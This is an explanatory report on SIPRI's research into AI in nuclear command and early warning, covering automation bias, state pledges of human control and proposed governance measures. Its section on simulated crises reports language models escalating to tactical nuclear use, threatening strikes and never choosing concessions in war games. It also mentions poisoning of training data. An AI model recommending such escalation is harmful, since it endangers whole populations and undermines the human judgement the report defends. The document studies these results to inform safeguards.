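# SIPRI's proposals for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear command and control

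## The risks SIPRI sees when AI enters nuclear command and early warning

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute in Sweden that has studied conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament since 1966. Between September 2024 and October 2025 it published four papers on what happens when states integrate artificial intelligence (AI) into nuclear weapons or the conventional forces around them. SIPRI's researchers call this area the AI–nuclear nexus. It concerns nine states: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

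SIPRI began the series in September 2024 with *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI, 2024), a background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh on the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces and the obstacles to them. In March 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by Fei Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), surveyed the rules that governments had discussed for military AI. The June paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, deals mainly with AI outside nuclear systems. In October, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a longer report by Su, Wan, Lora Saalman and Chernavskikh (2025), drew the work together. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the September, March and October papers and a two-day SIPRI workshop with outside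 experts. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded the June paper.

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, published in 2020 by Boulanin, Saalman, Su and colleagues, came from an earlier project that Carnegie also funded. It examined how AI might change relations between nuclear-armed states, after workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. Strategic stability roughly means that no state has a reason to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its arsenal. Boulanin and his colleagues worried most that a state might adopt immature AI in haste and suffer a failure that turned a crisis into a nuclear war. In SIPRI's press release for the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Saalman thought it unlikely that AI would itself trigger nuclear use, and pointed to regional tensions and misread signals as other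 factors. Chernavskikh returned to the subject in 2024 because machine learning had advanced so quickly since the report.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures used to detect a possible attack and direct any response. Sensors in space and on the ground pick up a possible missile launch. Software estimates whether the signal fits a missile and where the missile is heading, then passes a warning to human operators, who try to confirm it. Senior officers assess how serious the threat is. A leader then decides whether to respond, with the help of advisers and prepared plans, and a secure network carries any order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

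Much about nuclear command and control is secret, and countries define the term differently. Su and colleagues note that in China it refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American definition includes planning, decision making and the direction of forces. According to SIPRI's June 2025 paper, one leader can order a nuclear strike alone in France, Russia and the United States, whereas China may require a collective body to agree.

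Automation has been part of the sequence since the cold war, when the Soviet Union and the United States both installed what Chernavskikh calls rule-based AI. Engineers write explicit rules, such as which properties a signal must have to count as a launch, and the computer follows them. Such a system is predictable, and after a false alarm an engineer can look for the rule that produced it, but someone has to rewrite the rules whenever the world changes.

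Machine learning does without most hand-written rules. An algorithm processes many examples and adjusts numerical values, called parameters, until its outputs match the expected ones. The resulting model can handle cases that nobody described in advance. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are built this way and typically have billions of parameters, so nobody can easily trace how a given input led to a given output. SIPRI's warnings about AI in NC3 mostly concern this newer kind.

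Su and colleagues identify three places for it:

- **Strategic warning**, which includes early-warning systems and the analysis of intelligence and surveillance data.
- **Targeting**, where AI could help find and track moving targets and guide weapons to them.
- **Decision support**, meaning software that organizes information for a commander, predicts what may happen next or recommends a course of action.

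It is hard to tell how far any state has gone in adopting AI for its nuclear forces. In SIPRI's 2024 paper, Chernavskikh collected signs of interest from all nine nuclear-armed states, though most concern the military in general. India planned a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites. The US missile defence agency had reportedly invested in AI to improve threat detection. China's military reportedly used Baidu's language model, Ernie Bot, in combat simulations. Chernavskikh judged that none of his examples amounted to a fully operational advanced capability, and he had even less evidence from inside nuclear forces than from the military in general.

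### Errors and automation bias inside nuclear command

The simplest way AI could contribute to nuclear use is by making a mistake that people fail to catch. The standard example comes from 1983, well before modern machine learning, when the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and indicated that American intercontinental missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, doubted the alarm and, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer, chose not to report it. They conclude that human judgement can stop a machine's error. The incident could also be read less reassuringly, since the outcome depended on one officer's willingness to disbelieve his equipment.

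A more accurate system would seem to be the obvious remedy. It helps less than one might expect, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Here is an illustration with hypothetical numbers. An early-warning system examines 100,000 ambiguous events, of which exactly one is a real attack. It catches 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. The 99,999 harmless events still produce about 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

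0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

If engineers then cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, about 10 false alarms remain, and the chance that an alarm is real rises only to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10), or about 9%.

A second sensor helps much more, provided that it fails for different reasons. If an independent system with the original error rates flags the same event, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to about 91%. But the two warnings may well reflect the same mistake if they come from models that learned from the same simulated launches, or if a single model merges the data from both sensors before a human sees them.

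A system's record of false alarms also affects how operators respond to it. An officer who has seen a hundred false alarms will probably distrust the next alarm and may ignore it even if it is correct. One who has seen very few, from a system that otherwise works well, has less reason to doubt an alarm and less practice in doing so. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it critically. SIPRI's June 2025 paper adds that opaque models worsen this bias because the operator can't inspect their reasoning, and that time pressure can do the same even when the operator understands the system perfectly.

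Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish between two kinds of prediction. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile's path follows the laws of physics. It can't calculate in the same way whether an adversary who has moved its launchers intends to fire them. Nobody can observe intentions directly, and when a model is used to infer them from past behaviour, a guess may appear in the same format as a measurement. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore consider the promise of human control, which several nuclear-armed states have made, to be incomplete, since a person can keep the final decision and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about the situation.

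### Fear for the retaliatory force

AI could also raise the danger without malfunctioning. A state with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, which gives its enemies a strong reason not to attack. Smaller nuclear powers protect that capability largely by hiding it, in submarines at sea or on mobile launchers on land. AI that quickly sifts satellite images or sonar recordings could make these submarines and launchers harder to hide.

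Governments and the institutions around them take this risk seriously. Su and colleagues cite a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could expose US missile submarines and argued for supplementing them with road-mobile missiles. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have described similar worries in China and Russia about their own mobile launchers.

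A state that doubts whether its weapons would survive an attack can build more of them or move them around more. It can also adopt launch on warning, a posture that allows it to fire its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack", which often means much the same. Launching on warning keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but it leaves only minutes between detection and the launch order. A false alarm that would have been embarrassing under a slower posture could then cause a war. Shorter deadlines also strengthen the case for faster software, so the fear of losing weapons leads to the errors and automation bias described above.

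The link from AI to launch on warning is plausible but still a forecast. Russia and the United States already keep forces that can launch on warning, and did so before the current wave of AI. The United States says China may be moving the same way, and a retired Chinese missile officer, Yang Chengjun, has written that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads land. Yet Chernavskikh and Palayer list China, with India, among the states that typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would slow any launch. Su and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tied AI directly to the early-warning systems that launch on warning requires.

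The threat also depends on the size and variety of a state's arsenal. In its June 2025 paper, SIPRI expects the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, since an attacker would still have to destroy submarines, silo fields and several airbases at about the same time. India, North Korea and Pakistan have more to fear because their arsenals are smaller and less varied. In a crisis, the mere suspicion that an opponent can find all their weapons may be enough to make their leaders act early, if waiting seems to risk losing the ability to respond.

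### AI in conventional and cyber weapons

Most military AI will have no formal connection to nuclear weapons, but it can still threaten them because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, an overlap specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A state might use AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite, hoping to blind its opponent's conventional forces, and the opponent might conclude that someone is disabling its nuclear deterrent.

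Counterforce attacks target an adversary's military forces, including its nuclear weapons and their command system. AI makes conventional weapons more capable of such attacks by helping them find targets and navigate when communications fail. Autonomy is also entering nuclear delivery, as in Russia's Poseidon underwater drone, but the June paper concentrates on AI outside nuclear systems, whose effect on escalation it describes as relatively underexplored. A country without nuclear weapons could use AI-guided conventional weapons against a nuclear power's radars.

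Su and colleagues recount that in 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian forces used AI-guided drones in attacks that damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. India's missile strike near Pakistani nuclear command centres in May 2025 raised similar fears. These cases make the danger from conventional weapons the best documented of SIPRI's concerns. The strikes on Russia are also some evidence against the bleakest version of that concern, because they damaged parts of its nuclear deterrent and it did not respond with nuclear weapons.

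### What language models do in simulated crises

The argument about decision support leaves open what a language model would recommend. Researchers have tested this with war games, and the evidence has improved a good deal since SIPRI wrote about it.

SIPRI relies on a 2024 study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three starting scenarios. All five showed some escalation, which was hard to predict. The simulated nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

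In SIPRI's June 2025 paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer write that the models in the study by Rivera and colleagues often chose more escalatory options than "human participants", but the study had none. The comparison Rivera and colleagues mention between people and computers comes from earlier war-game research that did not use language models.

Chernavskikh and Palayer may have been thinking of a different experiment. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional US–China crisis near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. Even this study supports a weaker claim than SIPRI's. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o favoured an AI-enabled weapon for automated targeting more than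 the experts did, but all three models were also more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. The game offered no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether models are readier than people to use nuclear weapons.

Two studies from 2026 used much newer systems. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The table shows how often each model crossed four thresholds.

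| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column need careful reading, partly because each is based on only 14 appearances per model. The simulation also included an accident rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and this rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate. The figures for tactical use are harder to dismiss, and so is the finding that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games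 and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on separate scenarios, with no opponent and no sequence of turns. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the acting country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

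Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which looks much more restrained in the second. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one study counts whole games and the other counts single answers, but the contrast suggests that repeated pressure from an adversary brings out behaviour that a one-off question does not. A safety test made up only of one-off questions could miss that behaviour.

Jensen and colleagues also measured consistency, which bears more directly on decision support. They asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions but also chose nuclear use most often. Neither 2026 study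 had a human comparison group, so it remains unknown whether current models are more warlike than current generals.

### What has slowed adoption

Much of Chernavskikh's 2024 paper lists reasons why states might hold back: unreliable output, opacity, vulnerability to cyberattack, a shortage of data about nuclear crises, and old or inadequate hardware. Some of the experts he cites expect states to keep rule-based systems in nuclear forces for these reasons.

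Better models have improved reliability most. Current systems make far fewer plain errors of fact and reasoning than those of 2024, especially on tasks where someone can check the answer. Answers in a nuclear crisis can't be checked in this way, and the 43% figure shows how inconsistent the models that Jensen and colleagues tested still were. Opacity has eased a little because models can now write out their reasoning at length (Payne's three models produced about 780,000 words), which an officer can question. But the written reasons may not be what determined the output, and Su and colleagues still treated opacity as an open problem in October 2025.

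Cyber vulnerability depends only partly on the model. An opponent can corrupt the training data or feed false signals to a sensor, and even a more capable model may draw a well-argued but wrong conclusion from false signals. According to SIPRI's 2024 paper, hardening a system against deliberate deception often makes it worse at spotting new threats.

The remaining obstacles depend little on model quality. There have been few nuclear crises, so models have little historical data to learn from. Nuclear-armed states also keep their red lines vague on purpose, and an adversary's own officials may not have decided where those lines are. Connecting modern AI to old military computers takes extensive modification whichever model a state picks. Access to chips depends on industry and politics. The United States and its allies account for 92% of the value of the global semiconductor supply chain,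 and Russia relies on imports.

This uneven progress weakens the best argument for keeping language models out of nuclear command, which was that they are unreliable. Unreliability is also a danger in itself, but it is shrinking faster than the other obstacles to using them. A military that finds its models dependable in logistics and intelligence work will have a stronger case for using them in early warning, where it has almost no real attacks to test them on.

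## What nuclear-armed states have said about human control

Governments have responded to these risks mainly by promising that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. By late 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some version of this promise. The versions differ in how much of the process from sensor to launch order they cover, often because of a few words in the text.

### The history of one sentence

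France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the most demanding commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper they submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use.

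The word "informing" means that the promise covers the work that shapes a leader's decision, which presumably includes judging whether an attack is real and drawing up options. "Executing" means that it also covers transmitting and carrying out the order. "Critical" limits the promise, because a government can exempt any action that it considers less than critical, and the paper gives no examples. The paper doesn't mention AI, and the promise applies to a rule-based computer from the 1980s as much as to a language model. The three governments called the promise consistent with long-standing policy.

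In February 2023 the United States included the same language in a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles for other countries to endorse. The sentence had been removed by the declaration's international launch that November. Su and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that American consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion". Their October report adds that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had questioned the principle, partly because they feared it would legitimize nuclear use. The sentence was therefore not removed because a nuclear-armed state wanted more freedom to use AI.

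The second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of international meetings that began in 2023, was held in Seoul in September 2024. (SIPRI's March 2025 paper gives the month as November in its main text but correctly as September in a footnote.) The summit produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action that repeats the 2022 wording on human control and calls such control "especially crucial". More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including four with nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

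China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, the organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Blueprint bans nothing, and the countries that endorsed it took on no legal obligation, so the headline of an AFP story in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates its strength.

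Two months later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the White House, China had earlier refused to make such a commitment, so the statement was a significant step, but it covers only the decision to use the weapons.

Suppose that software merges satellite and radar data, reports incoming missiles and ranks three possible responses, and a president then chooses the top one. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision. It is much less clear whether it would satisfy the 2022 sentence. Merging the data and ranking the responses surely inform the decision, but the answer depends on whether they are "critical" and whether an officer watching the software counts as "involvement".

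The two governments have not publicly answered such questions. Before Donald Trump met Xi in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) urged them to tell each other which nuclear risks from AI worried them. In November, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still found it unclear whether either country had followed up on the 2024 statement.

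On 19 November 2026, after meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Croucher's (2026) summary of their declaration, in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists an old vow that nuclear war must never be fought, United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts, but not AI.

### Where the nine states stand

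In June 2025 SIPRI counted "just over half" of the nuclear-armed states as explicitly committed to human control over decisions on nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer did not name these states, but five made the commitment in the three documents they cite. France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the 2022 working paper, Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, and China joined the Biden–Xi statement. In October 2025 Su and colleagues still found no clear official stance on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea.

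Russia and India have since made official statements on human control. The table includes only official positions and draws mainly on *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the Arms Control Association, an American organization, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Main official statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| China | Biden–Xi statement (2024); arms control white paper (2025) | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "all relevant weapons systems" |
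| France | Working paper (2022), cited again in its 2026 NPT report; REAIM Blueprint (2024) | All critical actions that inform or execute the decision |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Israel | None | – |
| North Korea | None | – |
| Pakistan | REAIM Blueprint (2024); submission to the United Nations | All critical actions that inform or execute the decision |
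| Russia | NPT report (2026) | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy (2022); working paper (2022); REAIM Blueprint (2024) | "Human political control"; all critical actions that inform or execute the decision |
| United States | Working paper (2022); REAIM Blueprint (2024); NPT report (2026) | Informing and executing the president's decisions |

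**United States.** The second Trump administration has kept the American commitment to human control, although some experts had feared in early 2025 that it would abandon its predecessor's approach to military AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised a human "in the loop" for all critical actions that inform or execute the president's decisions. In its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, the Trump administration promised one "for informing and executing the President's decisions". Read literally, the new wording could be broader, because it isn't limited to critical actions, or looser, if one person somewhere in the process is enough. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old policy, which is probably how the administration meant it.

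Congress has taken a narrower position. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That principle covers the execution of an order but not the information on which the order is based. The Congressional Research Service describes proposals for fiscal year 2027 that deal with reports and briefings on arms control and nuclear risk, not AI.

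In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned new nuclear guidance with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. This could give a president more options to consider in a crisis, which may make software that compares them more useful.

Russia stated in its 2026 report to the NPT conference that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by its political and military leaders. Before that, outsiders had to rely on officers' remarks and studies of Russian expert opinion, which broadly favoured keeping humans central.

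The best-known remarks came in December 2024 from Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. He told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He gave two reasons: his forces had not yet fully studied the AI they were introducing even for routine operations, and weapons of such "colossal power" needed constant human attention. Better technology will weaken only the first reason, so Karakaev's position need not change as AI improves, though the word "currently" leaves him room to change it.

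China's white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions. An early-warning computer might not count as a relevant weapon system, so the Biden–Xi statement remains China's clearest commitment on nuclear weapons specifically.

In India, retired military analysts called for human oversight and transparency before the government took an official position. One of them, Prakash Menon, argued in May 2023 that India should declare that AI would not launch its nuclear weapons autonomously. The government stated its position in February 2026, when Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control.

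**Israel and North Korea.** Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and a pledge about how it would decide to use them would come close to an admission. North Korea advertises its arsenal, so it has no such reason for its silence on human control. Its silence is also more worrying than Israel's, because a 2022 North Korean law allows pre-emptive nuclear use.

### The case for using AI anyway

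None of these commitments rules out using AI in nuclear command. In its 2022 strategy, Britain promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves the option open. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 about AI in nuclear command, the Ministry of Defence answered that research was under way to understand and reduce the risks of AI in sensitive applications.

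The main argument for adopting AI is that it could give leaders more time to think by sorting the huge amounts of data from satellites and radars faster. Officials can present this as a way to keep their promises, because the three governments also committed in the 2022 working paper to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options.

After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a significant incentive for Pakistan to use more AI. Faster analysis might have helped, but hardly anyone can properly question a computer's answer in 45 seconds, so a person would probably approve whatever the software concluded.

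Governments also fear missing a real attack. AI could help to detect a stealthy or very fast strike that older warning systems might miss. According to Su and colleagues, such fears push states to adopt AI more widely and quickly. A promise of human control does little to ease these fears, because it does not help states detect an attack.

### What "human control" leaves undefined

SIPRI's main complaint is that states have never agreed which actions must stay under human control. Decisions about nuclear use draw on work that can begin long before a crisis. In the United States, Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the secretary of defense approves the plans. If software proposes half of the targets, it has arguably informed any later decision to strike them, but it is hard to say whether its contribution was critical.

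Russia's nuclear doctrine implies other steps, including receiving data on missile launches, judging how serious a conventional threat is and assessing damage to important state or military facilities. Software could contribute to all of them, and "a decisive role" for human judgement doesn't specify which ones a person must perform.

The same promise of human control may also require different things in different states, because their chains of authority differ. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. In India, only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorize one, while a separate Executive Council provides information for the decision. A rule that two senior people must independently check any AI assessment might fit India's system fairly easily, but in the United States it could look like a limit on the president's authority.

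Human approval can also become a formality. Under the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorized. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, but the system doesn't need permission to act. Neither arrangement guarantees that the operator has good reasons for approving an action or for not stopping it. Su and colleagues worry that automation bias will lead people to mistake a machine's suggestion for their own judgement.

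The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, has proposed a more useful minimum. Under it, decision makers should know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. A government could test its procedures against these conditions, for example by planting false warnings in an exercise and counting how often officers reject them. Having enough time is probably the hardest condition to meet, because it depends partly on how fast an opponent's missiles arrive.

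American policy on conventional weapons uses a looser standard. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supporters of this wording consider "human in the loop" misleading for such weapons because it suggests that someone supervises a missile from launch to impact, which is rarely possible. Their objection is fair for an anti-ship missile that loses its radio link in flight.

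Overlap between conventional and nuclear systems creates a problem. A military might buy an AI tool for conventional intelligence and later use its output in a nuclear crisis. The tool would have entered service under the looser standard for conventional systems. The stricter promise about nuclear systems would help only if someone noticed that the tool had become critical to a nuclear decision.

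The debate about conventional weapons has gone further than the nuclear debate in specifying what human control requires. A 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons lists what states think human operators must be able to do, including restrict a weapon's targets and area of operation, change its mission and switch it off. According to the Arms Control Association, states have not agreed on any definitions, limits or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations.

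Russia resists this kind of detail even for conventional weapons. It accepts human control as an important constraint but opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia is right that "meaningful" is vague, and SIPRI makes a similar complaint about "human control" itself. But Su and colleagues want states to work out definitions, while Russia has called talks on AI governance frameworks premature because states lack a common understanding. It is hard to see how states would reach one without such talks. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, so even governments that accept the principle of human control disagree about the term.

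Saltini and Pan, two researchers whom Su and colleagues cite, argued in December 2024 that without benchmarks and governance frameworks, such promises provide "little more than an illusion of safety". This seems too harsh for the 2022 sentence, which at least covers the warning and analysis that come before a decision. It is closer to the truth for the Biden–Xi statement, which rules out a machine that decides on nuclear war by itself but does not cover warning, targeting and advice, the uses of AI that mainly interest governments.

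Without benchmarks, outsiders also find it hard to notice when a government stops keeping its promise. The 2022 working paper committed France, the United Kingdom and the United States to transparency about nuclear policy and doctrine as well. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The working paper doesn't mention warhead numbers, so France did not strictly break its word. Its decision was at least public, whereas outsiders would not know if officers in a warning centre gradually stopped questioning their software.

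## The measures SIPRI recommends and how they would work

SIPRI's researchers want governments to back the promise of human control with limits on specific systems. In March 2025 Su and colleagues proposed a two-tier arrangement. All nine nuclear-armed states would first make a general commitment to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear use, as five of them had already done. They would then tell one another which nuclear-related systems they least want combined with advanced AI, and agree on limits for those systems. A limit might apply to one part of NC3 or one type of delivery vehicle, and governments could revise it as technology changed without reopening the general commitment. Coordinated national rules would cover related equipment, such as missile defences and underwater sensors.

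One alternative is a technical ceiling, such as a ban on models above a certain size in nuclear systems. Su and colleagues expect such ceilings to go out of date quickly, because models keep getting more efficient and it is getting harder to judge what they can do from their measurable properties. A ceiling that excluded the best models of 2024 would probably admit smaller ones from 2026 that outperform them. General-purpose models also move easily between civilian and military work. In 2024 China's military built a tool for intelligence analysis from a language model that the American company Meta had released to the public. A size limit would not distinguish between using such a model to schedule maintenance on a submarine, which hardly matters, and using it to summarize a missile warning for a president.

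The design resembles proposals from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, whose supporters want to prohibit some types and uses of these weapons and regulate the rest. SIPRI's version starts with a promise about the role of people and leaves any prohibitions to a later, more specific stage. This makes it easier for states to join, but it also lets them stop after the easier first stage, which is roughly what they have done since 2022.

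### Learning what the other side fears

In October 2025 Su and colleagues suggested that nuclear-armed states work in pairs or larger groups to identify the attributes of AI systems that they find destabilizing. The states would then work out how each attribute could create risks in different parts of nuclear command, and what might reduce those risks. For instance, China might name software that finds mobile launchers, and Pakistan might name missile guidance that leaves it less time to react. An opponent who knows about such fears is less likely to trigger them by accident.

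However, a government that explains which use of AI frightens it most also reveals where it feels weak, so each side will be tempted to complain about the other's programmes and keep quiet about its own. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a follow-up paper for SIPRI, recommends that governments also do some of this work internally, because their own ministries may disagree about how provocative an operation would be.

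MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a more modest approach in which the two countries exchange technical best practices on shared problems such as unreliable AI, without negotiating an arms-control-style deal. Each would send both senior officials and technical experts. Such talks would expose fewer secrets, but would also do less to show either side what might provoke the other into a nuclear war.

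A government can conduct a fail-safe review of its own nuclear forces to look for ways in which an accident, a mistake or sabotage could lead to an unintended launch. Su and colleagues cite an American review from 2022 and want any future ones to consider failures of AI models and threats to information security. This is probably the most practical item on SIPRI's list, because it needs no negotiation with other states. But the findings would normally stay secret, so a review can make a state safer without reassuring its rivals. States that already cooperate could share a framework for assessing AI risks. Su and colleagues cite the precedent of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

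### Standards for software, data and operators

Allies could go further and agree on how to test military AI. In SIPRI's March 2025 paper, Su and colleagues propose that like-minded states, such as Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, set national standards for testing systems that affect nuclear decisions. They could also standardize red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and perhaps later exchange the results. The NPT limits such cooperation on nuclear weapons themselves, so the most sensitive work would stay within one country or a few close partnerships, such as the British–American nuclear agreement of 1958.

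Testing reduces the risk that a military will rely on a system that fails in a crisis, but a testing standard helps only if it requires the right tests. GPT-5.2 was much less restrained in long war games than in one-off questions, so a useful standard would have to specify how long testers must run a model and under what pressure.

SIPRI also proposes that governments agree on how to select and document training data, and try to establish a norm against poisoning, or deliberately corrupting, the data on which safety-critical systems depend. The norm would be hard to enforce, because intelligence agencies would have to give up a useful tactic and victims might never identify the culprit. Su and colleagues suggest that states could begin with protection against interference by terrorists and other non-state actors, which rivals have a common interest in preventing.

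In their October report, Su and colleagues add that national regulators could set stricter requirements for AI in nuclear systems than for other AI, much as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does for riskier civilian uses. They also recommend a shutdown mechanism, based on a pledge technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which might prevent a malfunctioning weapon from using force unintentionally. In early warning, however, switching off the software during an alarm could leave a government unable to tell whether it was under attack, and an enemy who learned how to trigger the mechanism would have a new way to attack. The state would need a second warning system and crews who still knew how to use it.

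In SIPRI's June 2025 paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer also recommend training operators to challenge AI outputs and setting procedures for checking those outputs against other sources and systems. They suggest requiring several people to give approval at critical points before any nuclear use. These steps address automation bias directly, and a state could adopt them without revealing anything about its technology. However, a state that launches on warning would have very little time for the checks and approvals.

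### Red lines and rules of conduct

SIPRI's researchers leave it to states to choose the red lines for NC3. A red line could, for instance, forbid any single AI system from both assessing an attack and recommending the response, so that one error could not pass straight through to the decision. States could also set limits in national law. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to prohibit using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

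Su and colleagues doubt that states will renounce whole categories of technology that might give them an advantage. They therefore look to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that regulated behaviour without limiting the weapons either country could own. Under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, warships had to keep clear of one another and could not simulate attacks by aiming their weapons at passing ships. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covered, among other things, hazardous lasers and interference with command and control networks.

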